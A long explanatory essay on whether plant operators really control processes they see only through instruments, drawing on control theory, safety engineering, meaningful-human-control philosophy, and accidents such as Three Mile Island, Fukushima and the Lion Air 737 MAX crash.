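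The operator has found the gauge's error from knowing how the tank drains, without using a second gauge or leaving the room. This answers the sceptic's claim that operators can't check what their instruments show.

Calculating the starting level takes time, though. If each reading could be off by 1 cm, an operator who waits ten hours can calculate it to within about 3 cm. After one hour the level has fallen by less than a tenth, and the same errors could put the result off by 21 cm. The rank test can show that the readings are enough to calculate the starting level, but not that an operator can get it soon enough to use.

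It also takes a correct model. The control-engineering group syscop explains in its course notes that an observer (here a piece of software, not a person) works out the hidden state from recorded inputs and outputs and knowledge of how the system behaves. Suppose the tank drains at 0.08 per hour, but the operator still believes the rate is 0.1. The second reading will be 3.80 m, and the same calculation will give a starting level of 3.48 m and a bias of 2.52 m. Both are wrong, but they fit the two readings exactly. A third reading at 20 hours would reveal the mistake, because the operator would expect 2.99 m and the gauge would show 2.81 m.

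Some mistakes would go undetected however many readings the operator took. If the level is steady at 2 m, while the bias starts at 4 m and shrinks at 0.1 per hour, the gauge shows exactly what it would show for the draining tank at every moment, including 6.00 m at the start and 3.47 m after ten hours. An operator who assumes that the tank is draining will conclude after ten hours that the level is 1.47 m and still falling, when it is still 2 m.

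The operator has to do something to the tank to tell these cases apart. If they add 50 cm of water, the reading rises by 50 cm in both cases. Ten hours later, all of it remains in a steady tank, but only 18 cm of it remains in a draining one. Operators can therefore learn more by acting on a process than by watching it, if they can do so safely and still have the feel for its responses that Bainbridge feared they would lose.

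### What an operator has to know

No operator can know everything about a plant, and control doesn't seem to require it. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) propose that the operator's knowledge should be "sound" and "adequate". It is sound if everything the operator is said to know, and every inference they draw from it, is true. It is adequate if the operator also recognises every unacceptable state of the system whenever it occurs.

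Their definitions use a standard idea from the logic of knowledge, that a person knows a fact only if it is true in every possible situation that would look the same to them. If a car's warning light for low brake fluid is perfectly reliable and is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level, but not whether it is slowly leaking. If the light might be broken, the driver doesn't even know that the level is safe.

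This standard is too generous because it credits people with knowing every logical consequence of what they know. Moses and Shamo therefore add a more limited kind of knowledge. Their operator starts with what the displays show, adds immediately obvious conclusions, and then makes one round of deductions from rules learned in training. They prove that if this limited knowledge is sound, the operator also knows the same facts by the first standard. So if an unacceptable state looks exactly like an acceptable one, training cannot make the operator's knowledge both sound and adequate, and the designers have to change the machine.

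If an aircraft has only a "wheels up" light, a pilot who sees the light off can't tell whether the wheels are locked down for landing or still moving.

Moses and Shamo also apply the test to the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. In two of them, an operator corrected the treatment settings so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen displayed the new settings, but the machine used the old ones. The screen would have looked the same if the correction had gone through, so greater care at the console could not have revealed the error. The proposed remedy is an indication of whether the machine has processed the new settings.

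Adequacy is a weaker requirement than observability, because an operator only has to distinguish acceptable states from unacceptable ones, not every state from every other. The tank with the constant level is not observable, but suppose that its level must stay above 1 m and the bias can't exceed 2 m in either direction. If the reading is 6.00 m, the level is at least 4 m, so the tank is safe even though nobody knows its exact level. If the reading is 2.50 m, the level could be anywhere from 0.5 m to 4.5 m. An operator who treats every reading of 3 m or less as unacceptable will never miss a dangerous level but will sometimes raise a false alarm. Nuclear designers accept much the same compromise when they set safety systems to act short of the true limit.

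That rule depends on the 2 m bound. If the bias could be anything, no reading would guarantee a safe level. The result of Moses and Shamo's test likewise depends on which failures the analyst includes. If the analyst allows for every conceivable failure of every instrument, any display could also appear in some dangerous state, and operators know almost nothing about the plant. If the analyst leaves out a failure that can really happen, the design may pass and still mislead operators. Logic alone can't determine which failures to take seriously, so engineers have to use their judgment.

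### Losing control without noticing

Operators therefore control the process through instruments as long as the readings depend on it and the model they use to interpret those readings is correct. If either condition fails, they may lose control, and they may not notice. An operator with a stuck needle may see the same panel as one whose plant is steady, just as the censor's victim has the same experience as someone who sees.

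People can have control without being able to tell whether they have it. Drivers control their speed even though they can't tell whether the brakes still work until they next press the pedal. A sceptic could deny that this is real control, but that standard would rule out far too much. Drivers usually discover a brake failure as soon as they press the pedal, however, whereas an operator may act on a wrong reading for hours.

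The conditions are also most likely to fail in an accident. Heat and pressure can damage instruments at the same time as a leak or a blocked pipe makes the plant behave in ways the operators' model doesn't allow for. At Fukushima, for example, the water-level gauges lost some of the water inside them that they needed to give correct readings. So the argument is strongest for normal running and faults that designers foresaw, and weakest for unforeseen faults, where operators are most needed.

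Even in normal running, operators don't meet the conditions by themselves. Technicians test the transmitters, and engineers work out the models that operators learn in training. An operator who correctly infers that a tank holds 1.47 m relies on someone else's figure for how fast the tank drains.

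## The case that control belongs to the whole organisation of people and machines

Some engineers and philosophers think that control of a reactor belongs to the whole organisation of people and machines, and that sceptics and their critics are both wrong to focus on the person at the panel. An operator who starts a pump relies on a display that a designer laid out, a sensor that a technician calibrated and a procedure that a manager approved. On this view, control depends on whether all these people and machines together keep the reactor safe. The operator can know very little about pressure transmitters, as long as somebody else understands them and that knowledge reaches the control room when it is needed.

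### People and equipment as one unit

In the year after the Three Mile Island accident, researchers watched crews deal with simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. One operator kept walking over to the reactor displays, and the researchers couldn't tell what prompted him. When they asked, the operators gave only vague answers. He turned out to be reacting to the sound of mechanical counters on the panel, which showed the positions of the control rods and clicked when the rods moved. An experienced operator who heard clicking at an unexpected moment knew that something was happening in the reactor, although nobody had designed the clicks as a signal.

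Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with complex machines, call a crew and its control room a "joint cognitive system", which they assess as one unit by how well it keeps control of the process. The counters' clicks show why this can matter. Questioning the operators would not have revealed how they knew where to look, and testing the counters would have shown only that they displayed the right numbers. If the plant had replaced the counters with a silent screen showing the same numbers, the crew would have noticed less, even though the operators were as skilled as before and the display was as accurate.

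The analyst decides where the unit ends. A study of a display may need to include only the crew and the panel, while a study of calibration would add the technicians. This freedom is a weakness, because an analyst can always widen the unit until it includes somebody who knew the truth. In the case of the operator whose dry sensing tube leaves the reactor at 390 kPa instead of 300, including the engineer who knew that the tube could boil dry doesn't lower the pressure. An analyst should credit a unit only with knowledge that affects what the unit does.

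### A model at every level

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, if nothing keeps the process within safe limits, so engineers cannot explain every accident by looking for the part that broke, as they traditionally did.

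A controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of the process. The model covers the process's current state, how its variables should relate to one another, and how it can change. A thermostat's model may hold little more than the current temperature, the target, and what the heater does. An operator's model is mostly in their head. Accidents often follow when the model does not match the process. The controller may then give a harmful command, leave out a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The operator who holds the reactor at 390 kPa is acting sensibly given their mistaken belief that the pressure is 300 kPa.

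Designers influence this model because they choose what the operator sees. Older displays also showed whether they were working. If the needle of a gauge in a train cab flickered, the driver could tell that the engine's valves were opening and closing, that the gauge was connected, and that the needle was free to move. Once electrical signals replaced mechanical links, designers had to decide in advance what operators would need to know. If designers don't foresee a situation, they may not provide the information needed to deal with it. Experts have disagreed about how serious this problem is. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) concluded that engineers understood human-machine interfaces well enough that these were not a major barrier to digital controls, but Leveson, who was on the committee, disagreed.

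Designers and managers need models too, including models of what their colleagues are doing. A typing error in the data that guided a Titan rocket caused the loss of the rocket and its satellite. Each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the real data, but none was.

Leveson draws these controllers as a hierarchy, in which instructions go down and feedback comes up. For an American nuclear plant, Congress is at the top and passes laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turns them into regulations and licences, and learns from inspections and incident reports whether companies comply. Below the NRC, the hierarchy has two branches. In one, a company's managers set safety standards for the engineers who design the plant, and the engineers send back test results and analyses of what could go wrong. In the other, a plant manager gives the control room its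 staff, training and procedures, and receives reports of problems. Across the branches, designers should tell plant staff what their safety analysis assumes, and plant staff should tell designers how the equipment behaves in use.

John Thomas, an engineer who has taught Leveson's methods to NRC staff, drew the bottom of such a hierarchy in slides for the NRC (2018). The slides show a cooling system in which steam from the reactor drives a turbine, which pumps water into the reactor. An operator can adjust the flow by hand, or choose automatic control and set the desired flow. In automatic, a flow control system compares the desired flow with the measured flow and calculates how fast the turbine should turn. It then opens or closes a governor valve to adjust the steam supply, and a magnetic sensor measures the turbine's speed. The operator therefore moves the valve through the flow control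 system, and the NRC influences the valve only through the levels of the hierarchy in between.

Feedback is much slower near the top. The valve may respond in seconds, whereas a new safety standard can take years.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies this approach to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced a reactor's catalyst and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene to restart it. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. A protection system then closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, since it was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

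The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought the start-up was going too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The reactor had too few sensors to detect hot spots. The operators expected alarms and swings in pressure during a start-up, and nobody had trained them to do one. They had written their own instructions, which no safety expert had reviewed. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

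The operators also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and so did the designers. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Moerdijk is good evidence that looking only at the control room can miss most of what went wrong. It also shows that a larger organisation isn't necessarily better informed, because the designers shared the operators' false belief and so could not correct it.

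Leveson has turned this account into a method for finding hazards before an accident. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that 59 NRC staff tried the method in seminars and workshops, and found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is encouraging, though Thomas both led the training and wrote the report. The staff said they lacked the experience and criteria to judge whether a company had used the method well. Shin, Kang and Park (2024), of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, agree that the method can reveal hazards other methods miss, but find it difficult to model real control systems in practical detail.

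*Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes a later NRC exercise, which spent five months analysing a digital protection system using some of the documents from a withdrawn reactor design. Operators can bypass certain automatic shutdowns while starting the reactor. If they do so when a shutdown function is needed, they disable protection that the plant's safety analysis relies on. The analysts presumed that operators would make certain checks first, but could not find the checks, or the reasons for them, in the documents they had. Someone on the design team may have known the reasons, but an operator or inspector could not learn them from the same documents.

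Hollnagel and Leveson belong to different schools, but both judge an operator's actions as part of a larger system. Hollnagel contrasts a newer approach, "Safety-II", with "Safety-I", which is meant to describe what engineers do now. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

### Tracking and tracing

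Leveson's hierarchy shows who can affect the plant. Philosophers have asked what else is needed for people to be responsible for what such a system does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the conditions to apply more widely.

They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and know they should go out, but be unable to. Their behaviour doesn't respond to a reason they recognise.

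A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Tracking is close to the counterfactual dependence that Lewis required for sight, except that the system's behaviour has to depend on people's reasons as well as on the world. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts tracking with control in engineering, which emphasises the causal link between a controller and a system.

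A system can be under meaningful human control even when it overrides its operator, if it responds to the relevant reasons of designers or legislators. A system under meaningful human control can also be used to do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who can no longer control the car but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to several people. A pilot should check that the aircraft's systems will let them act as they ought to, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If one of these people failed in a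 way the pilot could not have discovered, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers should not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The reactor with the dry sensing tube shows how the conditions apply to different people. The operator wants to keep the pressure at 300 kPa to protect the core. With the tube dry, the plant tracks this reason only roughly, and with a stuck needle it would not track it at all. The designer wants the reactor to shut down above a certain pressure, even if the operator would rather keep it running. An automatic trip tracks that reason as long as its own sensor works. The plant manager may want to delay a restart until technicians have checked the gauges. The plant tracks this reason if the restart waits for those checks, but not if the push to sell electricity brings it forward.

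Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. The operator accepts responsibility for the reactor but may never have learned that the tube can boil dry. The designer knows this but may assume that operators will allow for it. The manager accepts responsibility for the whole plant but may know nothing about the tube or the gap in the operators' training. Then nobody both understands the danger and feels responsible for preventing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem with programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate the weapon.

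Appointing a "responsible person" would not be enough. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that this person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act. Kozlovski deliberately leaves open how much they must understand. For the sensing tube, knowing that the reading can be up to 90 kPa too low would help an operator more than knowing how the semiconductor sensor works.

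Kozlovski also raises a difficulty for tracking when the relevant reasons don't favour one action over another. For example, venting a damaged reactor lowers the pressure but may expose people nearby to radiation. If the reasons don't settle whether to vent, it is unclear what would count as a system responding to them properly.

### Control, oversight and taking part

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides the organisation's role into control and oversight. People exercise control before or during operation, by technical or managerial means. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or happens afterwards. By these definitions, an engineer who sets the limit for an automatic trip and an operator who closes a valve are both exercising control. A regulator's review and an accident inquiry are oversight, and they can prevent accidents only if they lead someone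 to exercise control.

Leveson, by contrast, counts the regulator as a controller. Her broader usage helps explain why a plant became unsafe over several years. Manheim and Homewood's usage is better for asking who could have changed what happened on the day of an accident.

Whether a person is in the loop or overseeing the system depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a person inspects the products of an automated factory line and rejects the faulty ones. A manager can describe this as an automated system with a person overseeing it, or as one system with a person in the loop. The same is true of an operator who watches an automatic level controller. The description can affect how managers run the system, but it doesn't by itself give the operator more information or time.

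*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements by how much the result depends on the person. It uses a model from the theory of computing, in which a machine can pause and question an outside source, called an oracle. Here the oracle is a person. A question is "real" if different answers, other than an order to stop, can lead to different results.

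- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, whose result does not depend on the person.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks one real question at the end and gives the answer as its result. This is a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction, the machine can ask any number of real questions and use each answer in its later work. This is a Turing reduction.

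A route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the times and stops with the driver. In a control room, an operator who can only halt an automatic start-up would be doing trivial monitoring. An operator who picks from a computer's list of recovery plans would be taking an endpoint action, and one who starts a pump, watches the level and then decides what to do next would be involved throughout. An automatic trip that nobody can block falls outside the classification because no human is in the loop.

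Chiodo and colleagues generally favour more human involvement, but say it has an unavoidable drawback. Each question the machine asks a person reveals something about what the machine is doing, which makes the process easier to explain. But each answer affects later steps, so it becomes harder to say whose decision caused the result. When a person only approves or rejects a finished result, their contribution is clear, but the machine's reasoning may be hidden.

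This trade-off may be milder in a nuclear plant than in an AI system that nobody understands, because investigators with a good log can rerun an accident on a simulator with one action changed. They would still have to guess what the operators would have done next, which gets harder the longer the accident lasts. The classification also leaves out whether the person's information is true, and an operator with a faulty gauge could make fifty real decisions and get all of them wrong.

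### Who answers for shared control

The main objection to this approach is that sharing control among many people may leave nobody answerable. An operator can blame the display, its designer can blame the specification, and the manager can point out that the regulator approved both. Leveson lists diffuse responsibility and authority among the causes of an explosion at an oil refinery in Texas City. If investigators can't work out how the rest of the organisation contributed, they may also blame the operator, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

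Defenders reply that sharing control doesn't have to make responsibility vague. Leveson assigns each controller responsibilities, the authority to carry them out, and a way to check that they were carried out. Tracing requires at least one person, not just "the organisation", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want that person to be able and motivated to prevent harm, not just available for blame afterwards. Kozlovski separates accountability (being a fair target for blame) from answerability (being in a position to explain a decision). For example, an operator may have to explain why they closed a valve but not deserve blame for trusting the gauge.

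The law can also divide liability when nobody can establish who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases in which workers developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, even though that share might not have caused the disease. This compensates victims, but it doesn't show that any employer was in control.

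A related objection is that designers are absent during the accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that people can control something without being near it or acting at the last moment. Their answer is convincing for faults that the designers foresaw. A trip can shut down the reactor at the pressure an engineer chose decades ago, even if that engineer has since died.

The argument is less convincing for faults nobody foresaw, because someone has to notice that the plant has stopped behaving as its designers expected. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that organisations often deal with slow feedback by delegating decisions to people closer to the process. In a fast-moving accident, those people are the operators. Investigators can trace responsibility to a designer years later, but the operators need the designer's knowledge while they can still act on it. An engineer who knows that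 the sensing tube can boil dry might help by telephone, but only if someone in the control room doubts the reading enough to call.

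## The case for leaving hidden and fast decisions to automatic systems

Engineers can build what they know into equipment that acts by itself, instead of waiting for an operator to doubt a reading and telephone them. People who favour this agree with the sceptics that operators often act more slowly than the machine and with less information, so they conclude that some decisions should bypass the operator. If the equipment detects the state of the plant sooner and more accurately, requiring a person's approval only adds another way to fail.

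Suppose that automatic equipment fails to call for emergency cooling once in every 1,000 times a reactor needs it, and that an operator under pressure fails to order it once in 20. If cooling starts only when both call for it, it fails about 51 times in 1,000. If either can start it alone, cooling fails only when both fail, which happens once in 20,000 times if their failures are independent. But the same wrong reading may mislead both. If that accounts for half of the equipment's failures, cooling fails about once in 1,900 times, which is still far less often than when both must call for it.

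The advantage of requiring approval is that a person can stop the equipment from acting when it shouldn't. The case for leaving the person out therefore depends on whether a mistaken action would be worse than a failure to act in time. An unnecessary reactor shutdown loses some electricity and puts some strain on the plant, but an unnecessary missile launch may kill people. The case is strongest where a mistaken automatic action does little harm.

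### Shutdown and emergency cooling

Nuclear plants already apply this reasoning. Under the British guidance, operators should be able to start a safety action but not cancel a correct one. At Three Mile Island, however, operators were able to throttle emergency cooling that had started automatically.

PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, shows how fast protection may have to be. Its *Renewed Facility Operating License* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as amended in December 2020, limits its power to 12 kilowatts. It normally runs at 10 kilowatts or less. It must scram, or shut down rapidly, if the measured power reaches 12 kilowatts or rises by 15 percent a second. At that rate, power would go from 10 to 12 kilowatts in 1.3 seconds, which gives a person little time to read a display and press a button. The main control rods must be fully in the core within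 a second of the signal. Operators also have two scram buttons, one on the console and one in the hallway, in case the automatic protection fails.

The limits allow for faulty instruments. The safety analysis assumes that the power reading could be wrong by 50 percent and that the first trip fails, so the reactor reaches 18 kilowatts before it shuts down. Even then the fuel gets no hotter than about 43 °C, against a limit of 530 °C. In steady running, water would not start to boil on the fuel until about 99 kilowatts, so it could boil without tripping the reactor only if the instruments showed less than an eighth of the true power. Large power reactors have a much smaller margin.

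Some emergency cooling doesn't depend on instruments. Many pressurised water reactors have tanks of water under compressed nitrogen, connected to the reactor through one-way valves that the reactor's pressure holds shut. If a pipe breaks and the reactor's pressure drops below that of the tanks, the nitrogen pushes the water in. Emergency pumps, by contrast, usually start when sensors register a problem, so a wrong reading can delay them. The IAEA's 1992 report on automation advises designers to use such natural effects where they can, before dividing the remaining work between people and machines.

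### Dividing the work

The IAEA sorts a plant's functions into four groups:

| Who does it | Reasons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, necessarily | The work is too fast, exact or repetitive for people, errors would be severe or hard to correct, or the place is too dangerous | Reactor protection, automatic control loops |
| Machine, preferably | People could do it, but it is long, monotonous or risky | Repeated tests of safety systems |
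| Person | It needs flexibility, rules of thumb or inference | Handling extreme accidents |
| Both | The machine detects and reports, and the person judges and acts | Alarms and information displays |

These reasons can conflict. An extreme accident may call for both speed and flexibility, and the table doesn't show which matters more. The IAEA accepts that no formula can divide the work and that several divisions may be equally good. It also warns that designers may give a function to people, whether or not they are good at it, only because nobody has managed to specify it precisely enough for a machine.

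The report distinguishes two kinds of manual control. In "hard manual" control the operator follows a fixed procedure, which the IAEA regards as a form of automation with a person as one component. It recommends automating this kind of work first. "Soft manual" control covers diagnosis, planning and working out new strategies, which are left to people. On this account, the authority behind an automatic trip belongs to the designers, who exercise it in advance by setting the limit.

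Designers should also avoid handing a task back to people when the automation fails. Bainbridge worried about the same handover and wanted operators to practise more, whereas the IAEA prefers equipment that is reliable enough that operators don't have to take over, or that fails gradually.

### Weapons with nobody in the loop

Some writers on weapons go further and defend systems that nobody can stop after launch. Wood (2026) argues that such a weapon can still be under meaningful human control if people set its limits beforehand. Similarly, someone who sets an office thermostat in the morning and can't touch it again until the next day still controls the temperature.

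Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can rule out many mistakes before launch by keeping the weapon away from farmland, or by sending it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also limit its range and set it to switch off after an hour.

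Wood points out that a rule requiring direct human control of each attack would prohibit anti-missile defences that navies and armies have used for decades, because these must react too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The rule would also count against mines and long-range artillery, which nobody can call back. Wood assumes that the people involved are competent and acting in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning during use.

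But a farmer may go out at night after all. Wood would reply that an artillery shell carries the same risk, and that longer distances and delays call for more precautions. This reply is reasonable for a weapon that operates for an hour in an empty desert. It is weaker for one that searches a populated area for days, because the commander's knowledge goes out of date while the weapon is still searching. An engineer who sets a reactor's trip limit has an easier job, because the physics of the core changes little and a mistaken trip kills nobody.

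*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) treats whether a person should confirm each of a weapon's targets as a question for testing. The person should stay if the weapon then hits the right targets more reliably, but if it does worse, safety can't be the reason for keeping them. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and describing a set of targets in advance, if the information is equally good.

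Davidovic also suspects that testing can make human control illusory. For example, testers might keep rejecting a correct identification because something near the target looks like a school bus. If the developers remove that detail from the display, the testers start to agree with the machine. Accuracy improves, but the developers have adjusted the display until people approve what the machine recommends. A control-room designer who judged a display only by how often operators accepted its advice could do the same.

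### What reactors were doing in 2026

In July 2026 researchers remotely and automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a reactor in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small changes in power, without anyone at the reactor moving a control rod by hand. The team began with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, a type of AI that learns by trial and error.

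The AI could do little harm. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auxiliary rod belongs to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. Readings leave the reactor's own control system through a one-way link, and computer commands go only to the rig. The AI therefore cannot move the reactor's three control rods, and the safety systems can shut the reactor down whatever the AI does.

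The rig also had trouble with the ultrasonic sensor that measured the auxiliary rod's position, because echoes from nearby objects sometimes caused false readings. Theos and colleagues moved the sensor and its target and averaged the readings. Averaging reduces noise but would not remove a constant error.

Purdue is also developing software with more freedom to choose. In slides from March 2026, Chatzidakis (2026), who helps direct the reactor, describes a system that scores each possible action by its forecast effect and picks the best. It rejects any action that would break a safety limit. The team has tested it with extra sensor noise and with a small error added to a reading. These are the right things to test, because a forecast that starts from a wrong reading may make an unsafe action look safe. Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit such software.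 This resembles the lack of practice that limits Bainbridge's operators.

The reactor building was still staffed during "remote" and "autonomous" operation. PUR-1's licence requires a licensed operator in the reactor room whenever the reactor isn't secured, and a second person on site who can call for help. A senior operator must be within 30 minutes or 15 miles. The licence already lets an automatic controller move one of the reactor's own rods to hold the power steady, so the new elements were the distance and the AI.

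Federal rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of any running reactor, and they set minimum crew sizes for power plants. No one may use other equipment that could change the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. Some proposals are more flexible, though they don't change what an existing licence requires. Rules for advanced reactors that the NRC put out for comment in 2024 would let a company propose its own crew size if it could justify the number by analysing what operators have to do. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reports a further proposal in 2026.

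Chatzidakis has suggested, in an article from Purdue University, that having staff in one distant control room watch several reactors could reduce costs. The July test does not come close to showing that this would be safe. A large power reactor produces roughly 250,000 times as much heat as PUR-1, and the test involved small corrections during steady running, not an accident.

China's plans are broader but less developed. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at a conference in Shanghai. Zaremba (2026) reports in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, citing China Daily, that AI would take part in everything from design to operation and maintenance. The plan includes models of the plant's physics, control of its equipment, coordination among AI agents, and "continuous evolution". If this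 means that the software changes itself while the plant is running, inspectors could not be sure they had tested the version in use. ADANES is still a proposal, and Zaremba gives no evidence that AI is running a reactor under it.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The main objection to relying on automatic systems is that they may act on a sensor's false reading faster and more persistently than any person would. This happened on 29 October 2018 to Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that had just taken off from Jakarta.

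The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing. They tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter the tendency. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle was high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

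The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The accident developed like this:

1. The day before, technicians had fitted a second-hand left sensor that a repair shop had set wrongly. It read about 21 degrees too high.
2. On Flight 610, MCAS took its reading from the left sensor. It did not compare this with the right sensor, which was working.
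3. When the crew raised the flaps, the last condition for MCAS was met. It turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, over about ten seconds, and the nose went down.
4. The captain used a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up. This stopped MCAS but also reset it. Five seconds after the captain released the switch, the reading was still high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.
5. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each movement. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

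The crew had little help working out what was wrong. The same false angle made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings wrong and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. Boeing's manuals for pilots did not explain MCAS. An alert meant to warn them that the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display that Lion Air hadn't bought. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it within seconds.

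A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false angle-of-attack reading, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration let it fly again in November 2020, with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't turn the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't raise the nose by pulling on the column. The alert works on every aircraft, and pilots practise for these failures in a simulator.

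### Better sensing, less authority

Defenders of automation can reply that MCAS never met their main condition, which is that the automatic system must have better information than the operator. MCAS used one sensor, while the pilots had a second set of instruments and a view of the horizon. This is a good reply, but it also means the condition is harder to meet than it first appears. Equipment may have better information than a person when its sensors work and much worse information when one fails, so designers have to compare the two in both situations.

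More sensors help, but with only two, a computer can't determine which is wrong when they disagree. The new MCAS switches off in that case, which is workable because pilots can fly the MAX without it. A reactor can't go without protection, so its designers add a third channel, though a common-cause failure can still make two channels wrong at once.

A separate safeguard is to limit what the equipment can do, which works even when nobody has noticed the bad sensor. PUR-1's licence sets such a limit for movable experiments, which seem to include the auxiliary rod. None may affect the chain reaction enough to raise power by more than 12 percent a second, a rate at which the reactor's own equipment would already be reducing power.

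Protective equipment can't be weak in this way, because emergency cooling has to deliver enough water to cover the core. Designers instead rely on it doing little harm if it starts by mistake. But cold water can put dangerous stress on a hot reactor vessel, and too much water can overfill the system. Eventually someone has to decide whether to reduce the flow, and by then the plant may be in a condition its designers didn't foresee.

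People therefore still choose the limits, test the sensors, and decide when it is safe to restart, even in a highly automated plant. They may also have to recognise that the equipment is acting on a false reading, and they need a way to stop it without knowing the cause. The Lion Air aircraft had a switch that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew used it when they had the same fault the night before the accident, and they flew safely to Jakarta. Their maintenance report mentioned neither the switch nor the shaking control column, and the aircraft took off the next morning with the same sensor.

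## What happened when readings misled operators: Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The operators at Three Mile Island could also override their automatic equipment, and on 28 March 1979 they did so when it was responding correctly. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were refilling a leaking reactor. The operators didn't know about the leak and thought the reactor was getting too full, so they cut the flow to less than a tenth of its earlier rate. Much of the core lost its covering of water and overheated.

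At Fukushima in March 2011, a tsunami cut the power to most of the instruments. When crews got some of them working again, the water-level gauges sometimes read metres too high.

Readings misled people in three ways in these accidents. A light at Three Mile Island showed that a valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators there also drew a false conclusion from a gauge that was probably accurate. At Fukushima, gauge readings stopped matching the water level they were supposed to measure.

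### The relief-valve light

The water that cools the core of a pressurised water reactor circulates in a closed loop. In the steam generators, it heats a separate supply of water, which boils to drive the turbine. The accident at Three Mile Island began when the pumps for that separate supply stopped. The water in the loop grew hotter and expanded, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The reactor shut down and the pressure dropped, but the valve stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours.

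A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was closed, and the operators relied on it. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

The NRC reviewed plants with reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, which also made Three Mile Island's, and found that relief valves had operated about 150 times and stuck open three times. A light that shows only the signal sent to the valve would therefore be correct about 98 percent of the time, and wrong only when a valve had stuck open and operators needed to know.

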